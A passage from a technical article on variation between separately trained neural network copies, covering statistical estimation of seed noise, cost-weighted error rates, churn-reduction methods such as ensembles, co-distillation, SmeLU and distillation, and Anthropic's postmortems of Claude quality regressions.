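If noise were the only cause, this number would average 9, its degrees of freedom, and would reach 19.8 only about 2% of the time. So some copies are probably worse than others for these patients, but how much worse is far less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from 0.3 points, which nobody would notice, to 3.6 points, which would make some copies unusable.

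The formula assumes that the copies are calibrated, and this may fail for a particular group of users. With several copies the clinic can avoid the assumption by using D, the average disagreement rate between pairs of copies on the group's messages:

noise variance ≈ D / (2n)

If the pairs disagree on 9% of the messages, the noise is 1.22 points and the chi-square statistic rises to 26.5. If they disagree on 15%, the noise is 1.58 points and the statistic falls to 15.9, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. D is worth measuring because the team already has the answers needed to calculate it.

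A correction can also subtract too much. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) corrects the variation in a small language model's loss by subtracting the full sampling error of the validation texts. When all copies are scored on the same texts, part of that error comes from texts that are hard for every copy. That part shifts all the scores together and adds nothing to the spread between them.

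Even if no real differences exist, a clinic that checks 20 groups has about a 32% chance of finding at least one result this extreme. The best follow-up is to collect new messages from the group that produced the result and see whether the same copies do badly again.

Small groups need this attention most because they supply few test cases, which makes their scores noisy, and few training examples, which can make the network's behaviour towards them unstable. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times to predict whether people earned at least $50,000. Women above that threshold were the rarest group in the data, and the share whose prediction changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group. From run to run, overall performance stayed steady, but a measure of the gap in error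 rates between men and women varied widely.

### More copies or more test cases?

A team with a fixed budget can train more copies, collect more test cases or repeat each test more often. *Memory or a Clock?* splits the variation in a way that helps with this choice. If K copies each answer n cases r times, then

variance of the average score = A/K + B/n + C/(Kn) + R/(Knr)

- A is the variance from real differences in quality between copies.
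- B is the variance from some cases being harder for every copy.
- C is the variance from particular copies finding particular cases hard.
- R is the variance from random token choices or other noise when one copy answers one case again.

The clinic's network always gives the same answer to the same message, so R is zero. Assuming calibration, the other terms for the second-language group are about 0.24, 1.52 and 0.20 squared percentage points. They add up to 1.96, so the average error of 12% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Going from ten copies to fifty would reduce this only to 1.3 points, while going from 300 messages to 1,200 would reduce it to 0.8. But finding out how bad a rare training run might be takes more copies, not more messages.

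Asking the same questions again is the easiest option but often the least useful. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements for nine chemical substances, ten times each. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 of 69 attempts on substances with more than one statement, and all seven failures involved the same substance. In their analysis, treating every attempt as independent evidence put the model's overall failure rate between 8% and 13%. Counting substances instead of attempts widened that range to between 12% and 42%.

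### How many copies?

The relative error of the standard deviation, about 1/√(2(K − 1)), falls slowly as the number of copies grows. The architect may also want to know how common unacceptable runs could be if none has turned up. If a share p of all runs is unacceptable, the chance that K copies are all acceptable is (1 − p)^K. The largest p that still leaves this chance at 5% is

upper limit for p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

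| Copies | Relative error of the standard deviation | Unacceptable runs still possible after none in K (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 35% | 45% |
| 10 | 24% | 26% |
| 20 | 16% | 14% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 7% | 3% |

Training ten copies is enough to estimate roughly how much results usually vary between runs. If none of the ten fails severely, that is only weak evidence against occasional severe failures, because a problem that affects one run in ten will be absent from all ten copies 35% of the time.

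*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on data in which 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed. A standard deviation is a poor summary of results like these, so the team should look at the individual scores and find out what went wrong in the bad run.

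Users will encounter only the deployed copy, so testing it thoroughly is enough for any behaviour that the team can test well. Another copy's poor results are no reason to reject a good model. The other copies are still useful for two reasons. The company will probably retrain the model, perhaps every week, and each new version is another draw from the same distribution as the copies. A large spread in their stress-test results also suggests that the training procedure leaves much of the model's behaviour to chance, including behaviour for which nobody has written a test.

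### Weighting errors by use and cost

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a service will fail. Hard and unusual cases are good for finding faults, but the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. In a classic study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

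To estimate failures in use, the team needs an operational profile, the probability distribution of the requests that the service will receive. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and combine them like this:

error rate in use = Σ (share of requests in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

The cells can be much coarser in practice. Here are invented figures for one copy of the clinic's network, with the cost of an error measured relative to a misjudged appointment request:

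| Kind of message | Share of use | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 70% | 1% | 1 | 7 |
| Medication | 25% | 4% | 5 | 50 |
| New symptoms | 5% | 12% | 50 | 300 |

A test with equal numbers of each kind of message would give an error rate of 5.7%. Weighting each kind by its share of actual traffic gives 2.3%. Messages about new symptoms make up 5% of the traffic but account for 84% of the expected cost.

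The team should do this calculation for each copy and look at the spread. If another copy has an error rate of 16% on new symptoms and is otherwise identical, its error rate in use is 2.5% instead of 2.3%, but its expected cost is 28% higher. The costs are judgements, so it makes sense to try several plausible values and see whether the same copy is still the worst. If the direction of an error matters, each direction needs its own row. For example, Zhao and colleagues note that mistaking a red traffic light for green is dangerous, while most other traffic light mistakes only hurt performance.

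The shares usually come from a log of past requests. If m of the M requests in the log are of a certain kind, Tunctürk and colleagues replace the single share m/M with a range:

from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s sets the weight given to prior ignorance. With s = 2, a log with 5 symptom messages out of 100 gives a range of 4.9% to 6.9%, and one with 50 out of 1,000 gives 5.0% to 5.2%. The range leaves out ordinary sampling error, which for 5 out of 100 is about 4 points in either direction, so a team with a short log should allow for more uncertainty than the range shows.

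Good profiles are scarce for language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) has no real usage data and builds artificial profiles by mixing four benchmarks in different proportions. Customers also use a model for different mixes of tasks, so the same model can be reliable for a company that summarises letters with it and unreliable for one that checks contracts with it. A single profile for the whole service would hide this difference.

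*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) explains that when a system is good, a team that draws test cases at random from the log pays people to label mostly correct answers. Only about 50 of every 1,000 random clinic messages would describe new symptoms. The team can instead label 300 messages of each kind and restore the true proportions with the formula above. More refined methods choose cases that the model seems likely to get wrong. *DeepSample* (2024) warns that some of them do not guarantee an unbiased estimate, so a team that uses one needs to know how likely each case was to be selected.

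### Telling a better recipe from a lucky run

Engineers usually compare training recipes by training one model with each. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes how this misled a team fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. The team had compared several training corpora and schedules before it retrained one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The usual margin of error for a benchmark of that size, which accounts only for the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. Training noise was roughly twice as large, and it invalidated five conclusions the team had already written down.

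The paper also calculates how many seeds per recipe a fair comparison would need. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, when runs have a standard deviation σ,

seeds per recipe ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 4.4 points, this gives 11 seeds to detect a difference of 6.3 points and 40 to detect one of 3.2, more than the team could train. But σ comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs were almost equal and one was far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than steady noise. So "twice the sampling error" describes these three runs and is not a general rule. One accuracy effect did hold up, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes that the team estimated from 15 separately trained models.

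Training noise puts a limit on what a bigger test can achieve. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual formula for comparing two models, A and B:

variance of the difference = (variance from the choice of test cases) + δ_A² + δ_B²

where δ is the standard deviation between seeds. If δ is 1 point for both recipes, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points. A new recipe that is no better than the old one will then appear at least a point better about 24% of the time, even with an unlimited number of test cases. In simulations of medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues found that a difference had to exceed 3 points before a claim of superiority was safe.

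That threshold may be too strict. Sanchez and colleagues took δ from earlier experiments whose test sets had between 16 and 188 patients. The spread in results on such small test sets already includes a lot of noise from the choice of test cases, so adding the variance from that choice counts some of the noise twice. They expect less variation on larger test sets, though not necessarily within subgroups.

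Some tasks have very little training noise. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four runs on the full training data scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. With a fifth of the data, two seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.59 points. The paper treats an improvement as real only if it is more than twice the standard deviation across seeds. By this rule, the 2.9 points gained by going from 20% to 35% of the data could be noise, but the 2.2 points gained by going from 50% to 75% count as real. The standard deviations behind these comparisons each come from two runs and could easily be wrong by 70%, so the second gain is less certain than the rule suggests. Still, the contrast with the Greek models shows why a team should measure the noise on its own task and at its own data size.

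### When full retraining costs too much

Few companies can pre-train a large language model ten times. There are four cheaper substitutes, and each leaves out part of the variation.

**Varying only the fine-tuning** is often the only choice for a company that starts from someone else's model. It doesn't measure the variation that comes from pre-training, which in the experiments of Chang and colleagues strongly influenced which harmful requests a model failed to refuse. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), which trains models on genetic data, measures both stages. It fine-tunes one pre-trained model with three seeds, then fine-tunes three separately pre-trained models once each. The variance in the second experiment comes from both stages, so subtracting the variance in the first gives an estimate for pre-training alone, though a very rough one with three runs each. A company that has to imitate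 a developer's fine-tuning should also check that its copies behave like the original, as Itzhak and colleagues did by comparing the average behaviour of their fine-tuned copies with that of the developer's model.

**Training smaller models.** Small models can help choose between training recipes. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) took existing small models, each trained on one of 25 collections of text, and compared their ranking with that of models with a billion weights. The rankings matched better on benchmarks where the gap between the best and worst models was large compared with the noise. This signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well the rankings matched.

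Small models can mislead a team about how much copies of a larger model will differ. Fehlauer and colleagues found that copies of larger language models become more alike late in training, while copies of the smallest never do, so small models can exaggerate the problem. They can also understate it. In the image experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, copies of the larger network differed more on photographs with changed contrast. A team can look for a trend at little cost by testing the models of different sizes that van der Wal and colleagues have released. If the difference between copies on the team's own test is still changing at the largest size, the team can only guess how much copies of a model a hundred times larger would differ.

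**Late branching.** The team trains one model part of the way, copies it and finishes each copy with a different data order, as in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. If a share t of the training is complete at the branch, then

cost of K copies = t + K × (1 − t) full runs

Training ten copies that branch off 80% of the way through takes as much compute as 2.8 full runs. The copies share their starting weights and early training, the period in which Kwok and colleagues found networks most sensitive to small changes. The spread among them is therefore likely to be smaller than the spread among separate full runs, especially if they branch late. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical case, in which only the last of three training stages was rerun with new seeds. Accuracy on trivia questions was 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%. These figures measure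 variation from the last stage but not how much more rerunning the earlier stages would add.

Comparing checkpoints of a single run takes almost no extra work, because most teams save copies of the weights during training anyway. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks on which these models varied a lot also tended to vary a lot across the last checkpoints of a run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Ganesh and colleagues compared the distribution of their fairness measure over 200 separate runs with its distribution over 200 epochs of one run, and found no difference in a statistical test.

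The networks in the fairness study had one hidden layer of 64 units and, unusually, their starting weights hardly affected the results. Heineman and colleagues used much larger models, but their correlation shows only which benchmarks are noisy, not that the two kinds of noise are equal in size. Two checkpoints from the same run also share most of their training, so they will probably agree on more individual cases than two separate copies. If the learning rate falls to almost zero at the end of training, as it does in many recipes, the last checkpoints may be nearly identical.

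These substitutes work best together with at least one additional full run. If that run's result falls well outside the spread of the copies made with the substitutes, the substitutes are missing something important. A result inside the spread is only mildly reassuring, because a single run can land there by chance.

### Tools that check a single model

A tool that detects a network's unreliable answers as they occur would reduce the need for extra copies. One such tool, SelfChecker, records how each layer of a trained network responds to examples of each category. For each new input, it raises an alarm if most of the layers it checks indicate a different category from the network's final answer. In reported tests, it raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. DeepInfer, designed for tables of data, works backwards through the network to find conditions that an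 input should meet for the prediction to be trustworthy.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the results of both tools. They had difficulty even with the original models and data, and more difficulty when they ran each tool on the other's models and data. Some settings, such as which layers to examine, were hard-coded for particular models. The two tools also computed measures with the same name in different ways, so their published scores were not comparable.

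Pinconschi and colleagues then built a common test framework, repaired DeepInfer and SelfChecker, and added a third tool, Prophecy, which learns rules from the activity inside a network. DeepInfer, which they had modified to handle images, generally did best, but the tools had complementary strengths. SelfChecker used the most computing resources.

The study gives an architect little reason to trust a published detection rate, though it doesn't show that such monitors are useless. SelfChecker and Prophecy also learn from the internal activity of one network, so engineers have to rebuild them whenever they retrain that network, and the detection rate may change with the seed. A team that has already trained ten copies can measure any variation by building the monitor for each copy and comparing detection rates.

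## Ways to make models vary less

If copies of a model disagree more than is acceptable for a service, engineers can try to make separate runs agree, or they can keep the next model close to the one already in use. A method that does one may not do the other. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) tested several methods designed to make separate runs agree and found that they did not work well for keeping a new model close to its predecessor.

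### Repeating a run exactly

The most direct way to make models vary less is to remove the randomness from training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 five times under each set of conditions. On a CPU, two runs disagreed on 8.0% of images when nothing was fixed, 5.7% with the same starting weights, and 7.9% with the same data order and augmentation. With all of these fixed, the runs were identical. On a GPU, two runs with all of these fixed still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because rounding made the weights diverge within 100 steps.

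Removing the rest requires deterministic GPU routines, which can be slow. In language model training, the slowdown is mainly in attention, and the other main operations slow only a little. When computing attention, many processors normally add to the same numbers in whatever order they finish. A deterministic routine fixes the order, so some processors sit idle while they wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can cut the speed of computing attention's corrections by 37.9% in a widely used library. Rearranging the work so that contributions are ready closer to their turn made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast.

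Qiang and colleagues say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry because it lets engineers replay a failed run and find out what went wrong. Shamir and Lin rule it out for Google's recommendation systems because the datasets are too large.

Even where determinism is practical, the choice of model is just as arbitrary. If a team fixes the seed at 42, every rerun gives the same model, but seed 43 would have given a different, equally justified one. The repeatability also ends as soon as anyone changes the data or the code. Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of one weight and got models that disagreed about as much as models trained with different seeds, and adding a day's data is a much bigger change. For the same reason, using the same seed to train models with an old and a new recipe does not isolate the effect of the new recipe.

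Batch-invariant serving has a similar limit, since it only repeats the answers of whichever model the company has deployed.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of models that all process each request, after which the software averages their scores. Suppose that a model's score for some input has variance σ² across seeds. The sum of k independent scores has variance kσ², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k²:

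variance of the average = kσ² / k² = σ² / k

Averaging the predictions of k models divides the standard deviation by √k, so four models halve it. In one of Google's advertising systems, the relative prediction difference between two single networks was 17%, so the difference between two ensembles of three should have been 17 / √3 = 9.8%. Shamir and Lin measured 12%. One possible reason for the gap is that engineers often shrink the networks in an ensemble to keep the total size constant, and smaller networks may vary more.

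The formula also assumes that the members vary independently. This is reasonable if only the seed changes between one ensemble and the next. But if the data change too, all the members shift together, because they all learned from the same data. With a correlation of ρ between members,

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / k

Adding models doesn't shrink the first term. If σ is 10 percentage points and ρ is 0.5, five models give a standard deviation of 7.7 points, compared with 4.5 if the models were uncorrelated, and no number of models gets it below 7.1.

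Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) found in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that each network added to an ensemble soon helps much less than the ones before it. They trained networks to classify photographs of faces, then trained new ones after adding data. With single networks, the old network was right and the new one wrong on 12.5% of all test images (negative flips). Ensembles of three reduced this to 7.1%, ensembles of seven to 5.5% and ensembles of seventeen only to 5.0%. Part of the reduction came from the ensembles being more accurate overall.

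Training and serving k models takes about k times as much compute as one, and a company can't turn a single network it has already deployed into an ensemble. Shamir and Lin describe further problems at Google, where most of the weights in recommendation models are in huge tables that hold a list of learned numbers for each feature of a request or an item. Every member of an ensemble needs its own tables, and looking up all those entries slows training. An ensemble of these models is also less accurate than one large model of the same total size. Engineers also have to keep the production models' special handling of unusual cases working with every member.

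### Resampling the data

Averaging over seeds does little if most of the variation comes from the data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* tests this on nine chemistry datasets of 304 to 4,658 training examples each. It imitates a fresh set of data by drawing examples at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples. Two networks trained on different samples disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases, depending on the dataset, though their accuracies typically differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points.

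The ordinary ensembles in this comparison had five networks trained on one sample with different seeds. In bagging, an older method, each network gets its own sample. The paper also proposes twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks on different samples at the same time and penalises them for giving different probabilities:

loss = (loss of A on its sample) + (loss of B on its sample) + penalty weight × (difference between their probabilities)

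The service then averages the two networks' predictions. The table shows disagreement rates for four of the datasets, for one train-test split.

| What the networks predict | One network | Ensemble of five | Bagging with five | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver damage from drugs | 16.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Blocking of an enzyme (BACE) | 16.1% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Heat resistance of porous materials | 21.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
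| Damage to DNA | 15.2% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Twin-bootstrap needs less than half the computing of five bagged networks, but its penalty weight has to be chosen carefully. The researchers chose a weight of 300 on the BACE data and used it everywhere, which lowered accuracy on the porous materials by 7.1 points. A weight of about 15 avoided that loss and still reduced disagreement by 9.2 points. With a pre-trained image network, a weight of 300 lowered accuracy by 26 points, while a weight of 10 preserved it.

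The design of the experiment favours bagging. A bagged ensemble's five samples together contain over 99% of the available training examples, while an ordinary ensemble's single sample contains about 63%. Two bagged ensembles therefore train on almost the same examples, unlike two ordinary ensembles. A real update adds new examples, and resampling the old data can't average over those. Bagging does make a model depend less on which examples happen to be in its training set, but the table probably overstates how much it would stabilise a model whose data change.

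### Training two networks to agree

Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoid the extra serving cost by training two networks together and deploying only one. This is called co-distillation. The loss penalises disagreement between the two sets of probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

loss = (loss of network 1) + (loss of network 2) + β × average of [D(p₁, p₂) + D(p₂, p₁)]

D is the divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare language models, and β sets how strongly training pulls the two networks' predictions together. This makes each network less likely to learn an answer that only it would give. To test whether this reduces variation between separate runs, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten pairs and compared one network from each pair.

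They also tried penalizing entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many answers. The penalty makes predictions more confident, which widens the top answer's lead over the others and makes it harder for an irrelevant detail to change the output.

| Method | Training cost | Disagreement, CIFAR-100 | Disagreement, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
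| Ordinary training | 1× | 26.77% | 15.22% | 76.00% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 26.55% | 14.92% | 76.39% |
| One network imitating an ensemble of two | 3× | 18.86% | 12.92% | 75.83% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 17.70% | 11.45% | 76.74% |
| Co-distillation and entropy penalty | 2× | 17.09% | 11.05% | 76.56% |

Almost all the benefit comes from co-distillation. The entropy penalty helps little by itself and makes the network overconfident. On ImageNet, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy rose from 3.7 to 6.2 points with the penalty, but fell to 2.4 with co-distillation alone. A bank that uses fraud scores to decide which payments a reviewer checks should therefore be wary of the penalty.

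Co-distillation may not raise accuracy in every case. Shamir and Lin warn that it can reduce accuracy, because it pushes each network toward a compromise that the network would not have reached if trained alone.

### Removing the kink in ReLU

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total, x, through a fixed function called an activation. A very common one, ReLU, outputs 0 if x is negative and x otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Training multiplies the correction to a unit's weights by this slope. The unit gets no correction from a training example if x is −0.001 but the full correction if x is 0.001, so a tiny difference between two runs can switch a correction on or off.

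Shamir and Lin think that such jumps early in training can lock some units into one state. Other units adjust around them, and the runs head for different low points of the loss. Their alternative, SmeLU, replaces the kink with a curve of adjustable width b:

SmeLU(x) = 0 if x ≤ −b

SmeLU(x) = (x + b)² / (4b) if x is between −b and b

SmeLU(x) = x if x ≥ b

In the middle section the slope is (x + b) / (2b), which rises steadily from 0 to 1. A wider curve makes the network behave more like a linear model, whose training is more repeatable. If the curve is too wide, the network can no longer distinguish different inputs and its accuracy falls.

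*Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* compares activations on Criteo, a public dataset of advertisement clicks, with 40 runs for each setting. With ReLU, the relative prediction difference was 36.3% and the AUC was 0.781. SmeLU with b = 2.5 improved these to 22.5% and 0.787, and cut the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.0144 to 0.0012. ReLU therefore probably produced some poor runs that SmeLU avoided, which may explain part of the drop in prediction difference.

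A smooth activation doesn't always make a model vary less. Swish, another smooth activation, did worse than ReLU on both measures at all five settings tried, with prediction differences of 39.5% to 45.3%. But on Google's own advertising data, Swish and several other smooth activations did better than ReLU. BERT, the language model in D'Amour's stress tests, also uses a smooth activation, and its behaviour still depended on the seed.

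The results from live systems are stronger. In the advertising system where an ensemble of three had reduced the prediction difference from 17% to 12%, a single network with SmeLU reduced it to 7.5% and was as accurate as the ensemble. In another system the difference fell from 20% to 10%. In a third, replacing an ensemble with one SmeLU network made training 33% faster. Shamir and Lin caution that the benefit may not carry over if the starting weights are very different or the data are shuffled too aggressively. SmeLU still helped in the Criteo runs, which used both new starting weights and new shuffles, so it is hard to predict how much variation would be too much.

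### Training the new model towards the old one

None of these methods refers to the model already in service. Distillation can, because it trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. When a company updates a model, the deployed version can act as the teacher. For each training example, Jiang and colleagues mix its probabilities with the true label:

target = λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) × (old model's probabilities)

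loss = −Σ target(answer) × log(new model's probability for that answer)

The label counts as 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the rest. With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. A smaller λ keeps the new model closer to the old one. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ, this method gives the same ideal model as minimising the loss under a fixed limit on how far the probabilities may move. In practice, they train with several values of λ and keep the most accurate model that stays within the limit.

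The ideal new model is a blend:

new probability = λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × (old probability)

Suppose 80% of images of a certain kind show cats and the rest show dogs, but the old model gives "cat" a probability of only 30%. With λ = 0.5, the new model gives "cat" 55%, correcting the mistake. With λ = 0.3, it gives "cat" 45% and still predicts "dog". In this example, any λ below 0.4 preserves the error.

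Imitating the old model only when its answer matches the label can bias the new model, because a label is a single observation. Cormier and colleagues had proposed a loss that uses the old model's probabilities in this way. Suppose the true probabilities of two answers are 60% and 40%, and the old model gives exactly these. When the label matches the old model's answer (60% of the time), an equal mix of label and old model gives a target of 80% and 20%. When it doesn't match, the label alone gives 0% and 100%. The average target is 48% and 52%, so training pushes the new model to give the less likely answer a higher probability. Giving less weight to the labels that don't match can remove this bias, but in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues the older method still performed considerably worse than plain distillation.

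A team can also start training from the old model's weights. In the tests by Adam and colleagues, this cut negative flips on film reviews from 6.4% to 3.9%. But on at least six of their 13 datasets, it made the new model less accurate than one trained from scratch. The method also can't be used directly if the new model has a different architecture.

Both methods tie the new model to one training run, which may have been unlucky. Shamir and Lin suggest using an ensemble as the teacher instead. The service still runs only one network, but the team has to train and maintain the ensemble.

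### Keeping the old model in service

Adam and colleagues train the new model without restrictions and keep the old one running beside it. For each request, the system uses the new model's answer if that model is more confident, and the old model's answer otherwise. This rule can't add any negative flips to those the new model makes by itself. They prove that if both models are perfectly calibrated, the combination is at least as accurate as the new model.

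A stricter version also measures each model's confidence during training, by averaging the probability that its saved checkpoints gave to its final answer. The new model must score higher on both measures. Another version feeds both models' probabilities into a small network that learns to combine them, with a loss that also penalises differences from the old model. The table shows negative flips as a percentage of all test cases.

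| Method | Models run per request | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model trained from scratch | 1 | 6.45 | 12.45 | 6.38 |
| Distillation from the old model | 1 | 4.35 | 7.24 | 4.95 |
| Ensembles | up to 7 | 2.18 | 5.51 | 3.24 |
| Choice by confidence | 2 | 2.53 | 5.78 | 2.45 |
| Choice by both confidence measures | 2 | 2.02 | 5.08 | 2.15 |
| Small combining network | 2 plus the small network | 0.63 | 2.64 | 2.02 |

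All of these methods were at least as accurate on these datasets as training from scratch. But the stricter rule hardly changed accuracy, because it rejected about as many of the new model's corrections as its new mistakes.

The new models in this study had the same architecture as the old ones and differed only in being trained on more data, so the gains may be smaller when the two models differ more. When Sheng and Lu tried something similar with language models, it rarely brought a clear gain. Adam and colleagues also tested only one update. After that update, the system users know is already a combination of two models. Preserving its behaviour through a second update would mean running three models, unless the company drops the oldest and accepts some new flips.

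If an update only has to teach a model when to decline, a simpler option is to leave the answering model unchanged and add a component that can only withhold its answer, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does. Such an update can withhold a right answer but can't replace it with a wrong one. The method sets the threshold for withholding by measuring how many correct answers would be lost on images kept out of training.

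### Adding new categories

Negative flips are especially common when a new model recognises more categories than the old one. For example, a network that could recognise cats may start to mistake some of them for dogs once dogs are added as a category. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studied updates that doubled the number of ImageNet categories from 500 to 1,000.

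Their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, but only during training:

probability of category i = exp(sᵢ + bonusᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + bonusⱼ)

The bonus is 1.5 for the new ImageNet categories and 0 for the old ones. If "cat" is an old category and "dog" a new one, the network has to score "cat" more than 1.5 points above "dog" to recognise a cat during training. "Cat" keeps that extra lead when the bonus is removed after training. To help with the new categories, the network is also trained to imitate two teachers, the old model and an ordinary model trained on all 1,000 categories. It imitates each teacher more strongly on the examples that teacher got right.

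On ImageNet, this method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09%. Using only the bonus gave 7.71%, and using only distillation from the old model gave 8.09%. A network trained to imitate an ensemble of eight new models and the old one reached 7.61%. The method requires one additional training run, for the second teacher.

Overall error hardly changed, at 32.88% without the method and 32.76% with it, because the old categories improved while the new ones got worse. Error on the old categories fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Since half the test images belong to each group, error on the new categories must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. A company that added the new categories because its customers asked for them might not accept that increase.

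### What stability preserves

A model that never changes has no negative flips, so a team can meet a target for negative flips alone by fixing nothing. Suppose the deployed model is right on 94% of cases. One candidate reaches 95% with 2% negative flips, so it corrects 3% of cases, half of the old errors. Another reaches 94.5% with 0.2% negative flips, but it corrects 0.7% of cases, less than an eighth of the old errors. The second is much less disruptive, but the first may still be the better choice if the old errors include urgent messages that a clinic's network marks as routine. A team should therefore report the share of old errors that each candidate corrects alongside its negative flips.

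Distillation delays corrections more than it prevents them. If each new model learns its target perfectly and the world stays the same, the blending formula implies that after n updates

remaining error in the probability = (1 − λ)ⁿ × (original error)

In the cat example with λ = 0.3, the probability of "cat" rises from 30% to 45% after one update and 55.5% after two, so the model is still wrong after the first update and right after the second. This delay may be acceptable in exchange for stability when the error is a confusing film recommendation. It probably isn't for a fraud model facing a new kind of theft, because the new model would still be trained partly on probabilities from before the thefts began. A team that knows about a dangerous error can leave the affected cases out of the distillation and train on their true labels alone.

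Methods that make separate runs agree don't force this trade-off, because they don't tie the new model to an old one. Co-distillation and SmeLU raised accuracy in several of the tests. Every run can still make the same mistake, but a team that can change its training recipe has good reason to try these methods before making a new model match the old one's answers. The first switch will still change many answers, because the deployed model came from the less stable recipe. Later retraining will change fewer, because runs of the new recipe agree more often.

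## Deciding on release and watching the live service

Even with a stable training recipe, a team has to decide whether each new model is good enough to release, and to notice if the service gets worse afterwards. Both are harder when outputs vary anyway, because a real fault can look like normal variation.

### How ordinary variation hid real faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and did not investigate until late August. It found three bugs that overlapped in time.

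One bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

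Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The last bug affected the fast approximate method that the servers used to find the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The failures also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

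Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product around the model. The table lists all six problems.

| Problem | Began | Fixed or reversed | Why it was hard to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Small share of traffic at first |
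| Senseless tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Happened only occasionally |
| Wrong "most probable" tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | Came and went with batch size and debugging tools |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Deliberate choice; tests showed only a slight loss |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Only in sessions left idle for over an hour |
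| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Several weeks of tests showed no loss |

Engineers found the harm from the last change only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Both incidents came from bugs and configuration changes around finished models, not from training seeds. They matter here because their symptoms looked like harmless variation, and a team that expects answers to vary can easily dismiss complaints as noise. In both incidents, several changes affected different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like an inconsistent decline with no single cause.

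The delay was costly for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that the company had initially implied users were largely to blame.
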